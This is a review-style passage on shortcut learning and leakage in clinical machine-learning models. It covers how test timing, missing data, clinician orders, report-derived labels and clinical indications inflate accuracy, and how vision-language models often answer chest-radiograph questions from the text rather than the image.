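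White blood cell counts show how strongly the timing of a test can be linked to survival. Among patients with a normal count at 4 am, 85.4% survived. Among those tested at 4 pm, 93.0% survived with an abnormally low count and 91.4% with an abnormally high one. Patients seldom see a doctor at 4 am unless they are sick. The time between tests had an even stronger link to survival. Survival was 78.9% when a normal count came less than a day after the previous test, but above 95% when an abnormal count came a year or more after it.

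Agniel and colleagues also compared models based on a test's result with models based on its timing (the hour, the weekday and the interval since the last test). For 174 tests, at least one of these models predicted better than age, sex and race alone, and timing was a better predictor than the result for 118 of them. For most tests, the best model used both. The models were deliberately simple and used one type of test at a time, so these comparisons do not show that timing would outweigh all of a patient's results in a full model.

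The hour of a test can reflect hospital routine or the patient's condition, as well as biology. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, a 2024 review, hospitals usually collect blood in the early morning so that results are ready for ward rounds, while a test outside the usual hours suggests an acute problem. The review also describes researchers who attributed a daily rhythm in the glucose levels of critically ill patients to the body clock, when part of it came from more frequent sampling of the sickest patients.

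### Missing data as a signal

A model can learn these patterns without any timestamps. The Michigan respiratory failure model represented a missing measurement as five zeros, so its final layer could use the fact that nobody had ordered a test. The amount of data in a record also reflects how ill the patient is. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) examined the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' physical status scale, which denotes life-threatening disease, had five times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1. A study that includes only patients with plenty of data therefore selects sicker patients.

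Whether a patient has a given modality at all can help a fused model predict the outcome. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) used data from MIMIC patients with up to four modalities: structured records, radiographs, radiology reports and discharge summaries. Among patients who had all four, 20.7% returned to hospital within 30 days and 7.1% were later admitted to intensive care within 90 days, compared with 13.3% and 3.2% of the rest.

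Liang and colleagues deliberately give their model this signal, as a row of ones and zeros marking which modalities a patient has. The row helps set how much weight each available modality gets. After training, a correction step compares predictions with outcomes among held-out patients who share the same row. For example, if patients with all four modalities were readmitted three percentage points more often than predicted, the model would add three points to the predicted risk of every such patient. The AUROC for readmission was 0.773, compared with 0.741 for the best competing method, although other parts of the design contributed to the gain.

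The row depends on doctors' decisions but also, as Liang and colleagues acknowledge, on which patients MIMIC's linked datasets cover. A hospital that installed the model would have different gaps in its data, so a missing radiograph would mean something different there.

Using the model could also change the pattern of testing. *ICYM2I* (2025) points out that hospitals may collect a modality more often if it appears informative. Having a radiograph would then no longer mark a patient as unusually ill. A useful precaution is to measure how much a model gains from the pattern of testing alone, as *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) does for blood tests.

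### Sepsis models before treatment begins

Sepsis prediction offers the clearest evidence that a widely used model's output can reflect what doctors already suspect instead of alerting them earlier. These sepsis models use only the structured record, but a fused model's EHR encoder would receive many of the same fields.

Epic sells a sepsis model with its record system, and hundreds of US hospitals have used it. The original version gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 20 minutes, and its inputs included antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested it on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They took the highest score in each stay, then repeated the analysis with earlier cut-off times. The strictest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood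 culture or a lactate test, any of which suggests that a doctor already suspects sepsis.

| Scores included | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, a doctor had placed one of these orders before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Evaluating all predictions made up to that point is therefore not a fair test of early warning. The AUROC of 0.62 included many predictions made after the doctor had acted, and without them the model did no better than chance.

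Part of the drop occurs because the model has less data early in a stay. To estimate how much, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but not orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell by 0.15. The difference of 0.06 roughly indicates how much the Epic model gained from doctors' behaviour. Among the individual orders, blood cultures mattered most, and the Epic model's AUROC was 0.53 before doctors ordered them.

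A model that follows doctors' suspicions also tends to raise alarms late. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) examined alerts from the original version in two county emergency departments. The median warning time before sepsis onset was zero minutes.

The updated version performs much better. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own past data. The AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 across the systems. It was still 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before the first antibiotic, lactate or culture order were counted. The original version did worse on the same patients.

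Even this test does not completely remove the influence of doctors' suspicions. A patient counted as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so cases that every doctor missed were not labeled as sepsis. The model was also in live use, and its alerts may have prompted some of the orders. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the updated version still uses medication and procedures as inputs.

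*Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who reviewed descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis that most prediction models are trained on. A model that predicts sepsis several hours before the labeled onset can therefore still flag it later than a clinician would have started treatment.

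### Recent evidence from fused models

Patient details can also become a shortcut by identifying the patient. Bui, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies*, examined a published dataset of 29,083 MIMIC radiographs from 10,479 patients. The dataset paired each radiograph with 11 EHR variables, including age, blood counts and smoking, and with labels for eight diagnoses. Its creators had copied the same EHR values and labels to all of a patient's radiographs.

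Few patients shared the same combination of values, so the combination could identify a patient. If a random split put one of a patient's radiographs in the training set and another in the test set, a model could match them by these values and repeat the label from training. The next table compares this split with one that kept all of each patient's radiographs in the same set.

| Input | AUROC, same patients in training and test | AUROC, different patients |
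|---|---|---|
| EHR | 0.960 | 0.592 |
| Radiograph | 0.569 | 0.559 |
| Early fusion | 0.834 | 0.594 |

Bui and colleagues confirmed the explanation with a lookup table that found a training radiograph with identical EHR values and copied its labels, without learning anything about disease. It scored 0.788 on F2, an accuracy measure that penalises missed cases more than false alarms, while the EHR models scored 0.791. Someone who saw only the first column might conclude that the fused model is good and that radiographs are of little use for these diagnoses.

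Medical images can also contain signs of a doctor's suspicion. In one experiment in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers asked a vision-language model to separate normal from abnormal chest radiographs. One of the visual features it relied on most was wiring, such as pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These indicate that a doctor was already worried about the patient, whatever the lungs look like.

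Neither study repeated the hip fracture team's matching test on a fused model. They show that fused models and vision-language models have access to this kind of shortcut, but they do not show how much of a typical model's accuracy would remain after balancing patient traits and process variables.

### When is such a field legitimate evidence?

Whether a patient detail or hospital routine is a shortcut depends partly on why it predicts the disease. A fall can break a hip in any hospital, so it is legitimate evidence of a fracture as long as nobody counts it twice. The choice of scanner doesn't affect the bone, so it predicts fractures only while the hospital keeps sending its emergency patients to that machine.

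Order priority is a harder case because it summarises the judgement of a doctor who has examined the patient. A program that sorts a queue of unread radiographs can reasonably use it. A score that repeats the order's urgency adds nothing for a radiologist who can already see it. If the program is meant to catch fractures that the doctor did not suspect, using priority is harmful, because those patients' orders are marked routine and their scores will be too low.

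Agniel and colleagues defend the use of process variables in some settings. A test at 4 am reflects a doctor's experience and impression of the patient, which often appear nowhere else in the structured record. Researchers who need only a general measure of health can get a better one by combining such signals with test results. But Agniel and colleagues warn that a model built this way might work only at the hospitals that supplied the data and would need updating as routines change.

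Whether an input is useful also depends on when the prediction is made. An antibiotic order is good evidence when counting last month's infections, but it is useless in a program that is supposed to prompt that order. Diagnoses from earlier admissions can be used because they are known before the radiograph. In Bui and colleagues' data, a model using only age and these diagnoses reached an AUROC of 0.741 on new patients, well above a model using the 11 original EHR variables.

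Still, past diagnoses don't predict every condition well. A rule that predicts a condition whenever it appeared in an earlier admission worked well for arthritis, which persists, with an F2 of 0.525. For pneumonia, where a past episode is weak evidence of a current one, the same rule scored 0.272, much worse than calling every patient positive (0.690).

Deleting a doubtful field may not stop a model from using that information, because other inputs can reveal it. A model could identify the scanner perfectly from the hip radiographs without any scanner field, and clinical notes can reveal a doctor's suspicion. Matching is one of several audits that can detect this dependence, but only if the variables to be balanced were recorded. Badgeley and colleagues noted in 2019 that the largest public radiology datasets did not include process variables or details of how the images were acquired.

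## How can clinical notes give away the answer?

Free text is harder to check for shortcuts than a structured field. A developer can delete the scanner's name from a table, but can't easily remove every phrase a doctor might use to say they suspect pneumonia. Text can reveal the label in four ways. Software may have extracted the label from the same report, the note may date from after the diagnosis, the note may record treatment for the condition, or the request for the image may state what the doctor suspects.

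An invented patient illustrates all four. A 67-year-old man comes to the emergency department with a cough and a fever. A technician takes a chest radiograph at 3 pm, and the model has to predict at that moment whether he has pneumonia.

| Time | Text | What it reveals | Known at 3 pm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:10 pm | Triage nurse: "cough and fever for three days" | Symptoms only | Yes |
| 2:40 pm | Doctor's request for the radiograph: "crackles at right base, ?pneumonia" | The doctor's suspicion | Yes |
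| 3:30 pm | Nurse: "first dose of ceftriaxone given" | Treatment with an antibiotic | No |
| 4:00 pm | Radiologist: "consolidation in right lower lobe, likely pneumonia" | The sentence from which software extracts the label | No |
| Five days later | Discharge summary: "admitted with pneumonia, improved on antibiotics" | The final diagnosis | No |

A database of old records holds all five texts, so a careless tester can give the model all of them. If the model ran at 6 pm, two more of them would be available, but by then the doctors have already diagnosed and treated the patient.

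### Labels taken from the same report

In most large radiograph collections, the labels come from software that reads each radiologist's report, not from independent diagnoses. A model that also receives the report can therefore predict the labels just by finding the words that the software used.

*CheXFuse* (Raju, Siddappa and colleagues, 2026) combined 2,129 frontal chest radiographs with the findings sections of their reports. The label, normal or abnormal, came from index terms attached to each report. The model puts image patches and words into one sequence, computes two sets of attention weights, and subtracts one set from the other to suppress uninformative matches.

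Accuracy was 70.5% with the image alone, 95.3% with the text alone and 95.7% with both. Adding the image to the text therefore meant one more correct prediction among the 211 test cases. When the image and text models disagreed consistently, the fused model's prediction matched the text model's every time.

The team also replaced revealing phrases with a placeholder, and the text model's accuracy fell only to 94.9%. The masking always covered phrases such as "lungs are clear" but covered single words such as "opacity" only half the time. The placeholder may also have become a clue. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) found in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* that replacing diagnosis terms with placeholders raised a text classifier's accuracy from 49.1% to 52.5%, while deleting the terms did not raise it.

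Raju and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists write the findings after reading the image. They present the work as a test of fusion methods, not a simulation of screening before a radiologist reads the image. A hospital could not use such a model for that screening because the model needs the finished report.

*Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design* (Shahid and Iqbal, 2026) measured how much difference the timing of the text makes. The indication is the reason for the examination, written beforehand by the requesting doctor. The study used 15,000 chest examinations with two images each. Software labelled five findings by reading the report's findings section and its impression, which is the radiologist's conclusion.

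| Input | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.643 | 0.117 |
| Two images | 0.694 | 0.131 |
| Indication | 0.749 | 0.223 |
| Two images and indication | 0.780 | 0.231 |
| Findings and impression | 0.979 | 0.836 |
| Findings and impression, target terms and synonyms masked | 0.973 | 0.749 |
| Two images, findings and impression | 0.953 | 0.699 |

Masking the names of the findings and their synonyms barely changed the AUROC, because the rest of the report still described their location, severity and change over time. Adding the images to the full report made the predictions worse. The image scores are low partly because the image encoder had been trained only on everyday photographs, so a radiograph can probably contribute more than the table shows.

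Independent labels remove the circularity. In *Using Multi-modal Data for Improving Generalizability and Explainability of Disease Classification*, Agnihotri, Ketabi and colleagues (2022) used 1,017 radiographs. Clinicians who had not written the reports labelled each radiograph as normal, heart failure or pneumonia. The best classifier combined the image with the full report. The timing problem remains because the report still contains a radiologist's reading of the same image.

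### Notes written after the diagnosis

Researchers usually exclude discharge summaries because the clinicians who write them already know the diagnosis and the outcome. Some keep the history section, assuming it doesn't reveal either because it covers the time before admission. Zhu and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,053 emergency patients from MIMIC-IV. They gave four language models different descriptions of the same patients and asked each model to choose the main diagnosis from a list of 50 groups.

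| Text | Accuracy | Accuracy with diagnosis terms deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Triage record and earlier medical history | 25.4% | 21.4% |
| Summary of events before admission, written by a language model from the later record | 39.7% | 36.1% |
| History section of the discharge summary | 45.3% | 41.7% |

The history section raised accuracy by 20 percentage points over the triage record, and deleting diagnosis terms did not narrow the gap. In a repeat on 1,091 other patients, the gap was 18 points. The most informative words included symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations that a list of diagnoses misses, such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut.

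Hindsight accounts for only part of the gap. A doctor at the bedside could have asked about black stools, but MIMIC has no emergency doctor's note from the time of arrival to show what the patient reported. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gap as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. They still recommend that developers report a score based on the text available at arrival alongside every other score.

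Removing the discharge summary still leaves notes in which staff record what they expect to happen. Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, predicted which of 1,956 patients would go home the day after planned spine surgery. For patients who went home the next day, the model received only notes from the day of surgery, but those notes still contained phrases such as "anticipate discharge tomorrow".

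The team used SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input words, to find the most influential words. They masked influential discharge-related words, such as "dc" and "tomorrow", in the training notes and retrained the model. They left the test notes unchanged.

| Measure | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| AUPRC | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Next-day discharges detected | 68% | 57% |
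| Predicted discharges that were correct | 61% | 66% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. The retrained model missed more discharges but gave more accurate probabilities. Cho and colleagues did not try masking random words, so some of the change may have come from masking any words at all.

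The filter may also have leaked information. For patients who stayed longer, it removed notes from the day before discharge onwards. This could leave in notes written several days after surgery, which would show that the patient had not gone home the day after surgery. A safer rule would apply the same cut-off to everyone, without using the discharge date.

Even a uniform cut-off requires accurate times. Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, point out that hours may pass between collecting a sample, producing the result and making it visible. They recommend reconstructing what a user could see at the moment of prediction. Older code does not always do this. Bui and colleagues found that the laboratory values in the radiograph dataset they used came from an unsorted query with no time limit, so some may date from after the image was taken.

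*Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026) lists the usual defences: filtering by timestamp, excluding discharge summaries and removing words that name the outcome. It adds that indirect clues remain after these steps and vary between clinicians and hospitals, so a word list developed in one place may miss clues in another.

### Notes that record treatment

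A treatment note can give away the answer even if it passes every check that it was written before the prediction. If the model for the 67-year-old man runs at 6 pm, the nurse's entry about ceftriaxone is already in the record, and it reveals the doctor's conclusion just as a list of prescribed drugs would.

Yang and colleagues distinguish this problem from ordinary leakage because the information is available at the time of prediction. Their main example is the original Epic sepsis model, which did no better than chance before doctors had acted. They caution that a drop in AUROC under an earlier cut-off does not directly measure how much of a model's performance depended on clinicians, because the cut-off also changes which patients and predictions are tested.

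Removing the names of treatments may do little, because the remaining words can carry enough of the same information to replace them. In the emergency data, between 42% and 47% of discharge histories listed a procedure. When Zhu and colleagues deleted treatment words from the language model's summaries and retrained a simple text classifier, its accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. They then deleted words for diagnoses, tests, treatments, medical history and the hospital stay together, and accuracy was still 49.9%, compared with 35.8% from the main complaint.

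These were 50 common diagnoses, and treatment may reveal more in other groups. Zhu and colleagues cite a rare-disease audit in which language models inferred the diagnosis from treatments mentioned in the text. This is plausible because some drugs for rare diseases have few other uses.

### The doctor's stated suspicion

The indication is the hardest case because it is available when the technician takes the image. CaMCheX, the model in *Clinically-aligned Multi-modal Chest X-ray Classification*, combines one or more radiographs with the indication, any history given with it and the vital signs. Its developers tested combinations of these inputs on MIMIC radiographs with 26 labels. Their main measure, mean average precision, is close to an AUPRC averaged over the labels.

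| Input | Mean average precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One image | 0.346 | 0.837 |
| All images | 0.392 | 0.859 |
| Indication | 0.268 | 0.745 |
| Vital signs | 0.128 | 0.580 |
| All images and indication | 0.551 | 0.903 |
| All images, indication and vital signs | 0.576 | 0.916 |

The indication alone was less accurate than the images, but adding it to them raised mean average precision by 0.159. Using all the images instead of one raised it by 0.046. Vital signs were of little use alone, and adding them to the other inputs raised mean average precision by 0.025.

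The indication could help the model interpret an ambiguous shadow, as it helps a radiologist. It could also help the model predict what the radiologist will write, whether or not the image supports it. The ablations cannot separate these two effects, because the labels come from reports by radiologists who normally see the indication before they read the image.

One example input for CaMCheX describes a man with fluid around both lungs, "s/p drainage r/o ptx", meaning that doctors have drained the fluid and want to rule out a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. This text contains a known diagnosis, its treatment and a suspected complication.

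Models use more from such text than the names of diseases. Jacenków, O'Neil and Tsaftaris (2022), in *Indication as Prior Knowledge for Multimodal Disease Classification in Chest Radiographs*, labelled about 210,000 MIMIC studies with software that read the full reports. When they ran the same software on the indications alone, its AUROC, pooled over 14 labels, was 0.533, close to chance. A language model trained on the indications reached 0.817, an image model 0.844 and a fused model 0.878. Consistent with this, Shahid and Iqbal still got an AUROC of 0.75 after masking the names of the findings and their synonyms in the indications.

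For some conditions, the indication predicted the label better than the image did. For pneumothorax, the AUROC was 0.865 for the text model and 0.783 for the image model; for pneumonia, it was 0.689 and 0.661. A radiograph can show a pneumothorax directly, so the text model may have learned which patients had a known pneumothorax or a recent procedure that can cause one. Jacenków and colleagues did not test this explanation.

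### Useful context or an echo?

Clinicians read the history too. All five clinicians consulted for CaMCheX said they routinely look at the indication alongside the image. The history can change what a shadow on the lung means, so a model that ignores it loses real evidence.

This reply justifies using the indication but does not show that the model adds anything to it. *A Review of Challenges and Opportunities in Machine Learning for Health* warned in 2018 that a model might draw on clinicians' initial hypotheses in the record and so confirm that those hypotheses were consistent, instead of predicting a diagnosis from the relevant data.

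A model can appear accurate just by repeating the doctor's suspicion. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 have requests that mention pneumonia, and 80 of those 200 have it. Of the other 800, 20 have it. A model that only checks whether the request mentions pneumonia has an AUROC of 0.83. Within either group its AUROC is 0.5, and it misses all 20 patients whose pneumonia nobody suspected. Developers should therefore report accuracy separately for patients whose doctors did and did not suspect the disease. A model that uses the image well should beat chance in both groups.

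The source of the labels matters as much. In *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning*, Fytas, Selby and colleagues (2026) had two consultant radiologists label 650 radiographs from Cambridge without seeing the history or the report. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements. The two consultants also labelled the original reports without seeing the images.

One consultant's reading of the reports gave 618 positive labels, of which 245 (40%) were negative in the labels from the images. For consolidation, an area of lung filled with fluid or other material, 63% of the positive report labels were negative or uncertain in the image labels. Conversely, 59% of the positive image labels were negative in the reports.

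The senior radiologist attributed many of the disagreements to the missing history. A reader without the history may call a shadow an opacity, while a radiologist who knows the patient has a fever calls it consolidation. The history may have helped the original radiologist name the finding correctly, or it may have led them to the name they expected. The labels from the images are imperfect too, because the two consultants often disagreed with each other before the senior radiologist stepped in.

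It would still be useful to score a model against both the reports and image labels from readers who didn't have the history. If adding the indication improves agreement with the reports but not with the image labels, the model may be predicting the radiologist's wording. But the image labels could also penalise a model for using the history correctly. A stronger test would use a result that depends on neither the request nor the radiologist's opinion, such as a later CT scan read without knowledge of either. If the indication improved prediction of that result, it would be providing useful context.

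For models claimed to give early warning, Yang and colleagues propose comparing the time of the alert with the first recorded sign of suspicion, such as a phrase in a note or an order for a relevant test. Separately, reviewers who don't know what happened later look at the record as it stood at successive times and judge when the change in the patient first became recognisable. An alert that comes after that point but before the first recorded suspicion is evidence that the model detected the change from the patient's condition. It does not prove that the model detected the change before the doctor did, because the doctor may have been worried for hours before writing anything down.

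## Do models still use the image when text is available?

The fused networks described so far learn from a hospital's own records, and modality imbalance can leave their image encoders undertrained. A vision-language model can also make little use of the image because developers usually build it on a language model already trained on vast amounts of text, so it can often produce a plausible diagnosis from the words alone. To test whether the image still affects the answer, researchers change or remove one input and leave the rest unchanged.

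### When the text contradicts the image

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 chest radiographs from MIMIC, each with text from the same patient's record. Half were normal, and half showed exactly one of five findings, such as fluid around the lung or an enlarged heart. Eight models classified each radiograph as normal or abnormal.

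The researchers then made the radiograph and text conflict by replacing one of them with that of a patient who had the opposite label. In the text swap, they replaced the text, so a normal radiograph might be paired with a description of fluid around the lung. In the image swap, they replaced the radiograph.

In both tests, answers are scored against the original patient's label. A high score therefore means that the model followed the image after a text swap, or the text after an image swap. The table gives the accuracy of four of the models.

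| Model | Matching text and image | Text swapped | Image swapped | Text alone | Image alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2-VL | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.50 |

GPT-5's drop from 0.83 to 0.18 after a text swap is about what we would expect from a program that reads only the text. If such a program is right 83% of the time, it gives the other patient's label 83% of the time after a text swap and scores 0.17. An image swap doesn't affect it, so it still scores 0.83. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro match such a program to within 0.01.

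The low score under conflict therefore adds little to what the other columns show. Both models can get about two thirds of the cases right from the radiograph, but adding it to the text did not raise their accuracy. MedGemma, a smaller model adapted to medicine, scored slightly higher under the text swap (0.28), but it was more accurate with text alone (0.81) than with text and image together (0.76).

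Restrepo and colleagues also report the negative flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after a change:

negative flip rate = (cases right before and wrong after) / (cases right before)

The published flip rates for the text swap are too low to fit the formula. GPT-5's accuracy fell by 0.65 from 0.83, so at least 78% of its correct answers (0.65 / 0.83) must have flipped, but the reported rate is 62%. The accuracies are safer to rely on here.

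### Was following the text a mistake?

The answer depends on what the text was, which the paper describes inconsistently, as a radiology report in some places and as the clinical history or indication in others. Software extracted the labels from the reports, so if the models received those reports, relying on the text was the best way to score well.

The score of 0.83 from text alone suggests that the models were given more text than an indication. The language model that Jacenków and colleagues trained on MIMIC indications had an AUROC of 0.817, and GPT-5, without such training, would probably not do better from the same kind of text. However, the two studies used different sets of labels, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

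Even with a genuine history, preferring the text can be sensible for a model that reads radiographs poorly. Suppose that the text points to the right answer 83% of the time and the image 67% of the time, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the text is right are

(0.83 × 0.33) : (0.17 × 0.67), or about 2.4 to 1

A model that followed the text whenever it disagreed with the image would be right 71% of the time. The text swap makes the text wrong in every case, so it penalises models for following the text, even though doing so works well on ordinary records.

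This defence fails for the patients who most need a second opinion. If a clerk files a report under the wrong name, or a doctor's first guess is mistaken, an independent reading of the image could catch the error, but a model that follows the text will repeat it. Restrepo and colleagues also told the models to give the image priority over the report, and the results hardly changed, so for these models at least, a hospital could not solve the problem by rewording the prompt.

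### Irrelevant earlier reports

Some hospital software automatically retrieves old documents and adds them to a model's input. To imitate this, Restrepo and colleagues had GPT-5 write five earlier reports, dated three to 12 months before the radiograph. The reports covered a brain MRI, an abdominal CT scan, a wrist ultrasound, a knee X-ray and an earlier chest X-ray. They were all normal when the current radiograph was abnormal, and all abnormal when it was normal. The current text still matched the current image.

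| Model | Accuracy without earlier reports | Accuracy with up to five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| MedGemma | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| MedGemma 1.5 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Janus-Pro | 0.70 | 0.53 |

Fewer than 3% of the two large commercial models' correct answers became wrong, compared with 21% for Janus-Pro, a small open model. Medical training did not reliably help, and the newer MedGemma was much easier to distract than the older version.

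One of the five "irrelevant" reports describes an earlier chest X-ray, which a radiologist would want to see because a new finding means something different from one that has been there for months. A contradictory earlier chest report should not change the answer about today's image, but it is a much harder distraction than a report on a knee. The accuracies above do not separate the two kinds of report.

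The weaker models were also sensitive to wording. Restrepo and colleagues asked the same question in four ways and measured agreement among the answers, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the experiments with swapped inputs, agreement was about 0.75 for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but 0.05 for Janus-Pro.

### Swapping the image while the question stays fixed

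Restrepo's models could rely on detailed text. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026), most questions only name a finding, as in "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?", and include no patient notes. A model can therefore answer them well across patients only by using the image.

They tested five vision-language models. For comparison, they added two language models that received only the question, and a simple classifier that received only the image. Each system first answered with the original radiograph and then with two replacements. If the original shows pneumonia, the same-label swap uses another patient's radiograph that also shows pneumonia, so the correct answer stays the same. The opposite-label swap uses one without pneumonia, so the correct answer changes.

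Three rates summarise what happens to the answers that were correct on the original image:

- The unrelated-image answer rate is the share that stay the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate is the share that change after an opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium is the flip rate minus the share that change after a same-label swap.

A model that gave random answers would also have a high flip rate, so the premium subtracts the rate of changes after same-label swaps, where the correct answer stays the same. Gemma-4-26B, for example, changed 54% of its correct answers after an opposite-label swap and 22% after a same-label swap, a premium of about 31 points. A program that gives the same answer for every image has a premium of 0.

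| System | Unrelated-image answer rate | Opposite-label flip rate | Premium | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 | Uses image |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 | Uses image |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 | Uses image |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 | Unstable |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |
| Image-only classifier | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 | Uses image |
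| Text-only models | 100% | 0% | 0 | Ignores image |

LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when it reversed. Each system fell into the same category as before when the team repeated the test on 1,380 questions from Stanford's CheXpert dataset.

The paper emphasises that the systems in the "uses image" group kept about half of their correct answers when the label reversed. These vision-language models probably kept most of those answers because they misread the new radiograph, not because they took the answer from the question. The image-only classifier, which never sees the question, kept 40% of its correct answers because it misread the new radiograph.

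Reading ability also varied by disease. The four systems in this group changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers for pneumonia and consolidation. For atelectasis, a collapsed area of lung, three of them changed only 2% to 6%.

A flip shows that something in the image affected the answer, but it may not have been the disease. Lotfinia and colleagues matched the replacement radiographs only on the label, so the two images could also differ in tubes, wires or the type of machine. They also blacked out the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. On 100 radiographs with a finding, this changed 21% to 28% of the correct answers of the three vision-language models in the "uses image" group. Blacking out a box of the same size in a corner changed about 5%.

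When two radiologists read the same altered images, one changed 38% of their correct answers and the other changed 13%. Evidently, human readers can also often answer from the rest of the image, and one of the radiologists judged only half of the marked boxes accurate. The models' figures are therefore not abnormally low.

### How the text-only model and the radiologists scored

One text-only system, a 27-billion-parameter version of MedGemma, scored 55.3% across all 2,548 questions, higher than LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9%) and Mistral (46.6%), which both received the radiograph. It answered yes to 93% of the questions about findings. It scored 91.8% on a set of 452 questions in which the finding was always present, but always answering yes would have scored 100%.

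Its lead over LLaVA-Med-7B and Mistral shrank on the 1,976 questions that need the image. On these questions, its balanced accuracy (averaged over "yes" and "no" cases) was 53.0%, compared with 50.0% for LLaVA-Med-7B and 48.9% for Mistral. Guessing would give 50%. Gemma-4-26B, the best vision-language model, reached 63.4%.

On 200 radiographs, half of them with the finding, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%. The main weakness of the systems that used the image was false alarms, as they reported a finding in 40% to 49% of the radiographs without one. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists, who saw the images at 512 by 512 pixels while the systems received them at 224 by 224.

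The ranking reversed on a second set of 80 radiographs, all with the finding. LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100% by answering yes every time, while three radiologists scored between 59% and 81%. A higher score is weak evidence that a model outperforms radiologists unless the test includes enough patients without the disease.

### An image swap on harder questions

Lotfinia and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu, Fu and colleagues ran a similar test on commercial models, using the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) Image Challenge. This public quiz shows an image and offers five diagnoses, often with only the text "What is the diagnosis?" For 40 questions, the team replaced the image with one showing a disease from the wrong options, so that option became the correct answer.

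GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, when a new image changed the correct answer. Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned pairings of images and answers instead of interpreting what the image shows. The results also suggest that the models made some use of the image, because a model that ignored it would have repeated its old answer and scored close to zero. GPT-5 gave the new image's diagnosis about half the time, far above the 20% expected from guessing.

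Some of the drop may come from the replacement images, which the team found through a web search and checked by hand. In one published example, the new image was supposed to show a cerebral aneurysm, but all five models answered Paget disease, a bone disorder. Because they all gave the same wrong answer, the image may be at fault. The original scores may also be too high, because the quiz is public and its questions could have been in the models' training data.

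### Medical tests that models can pass without the image

The simplest test is to remove the image. Gu and colleagues did this with the NEJM quiz and a similar one from *JAMA*. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested newer models on MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 expert-level questions. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) pooled 7,706 questions from six sources, including these three sets. It averaged the results of 13 configurations of open models and tested GPT-5.4 separately.

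| Questions | Model | With image | Without image | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | GPT-5 | 86.6% | 82.9% | Gu and colleagues |
| NEJM | GPT-5 | 80.9% | 67.6% | Gu and colleagues |
| NEJM, image needed | GPT-5 | 66.3% | 37.7% | Gu and colleagues |
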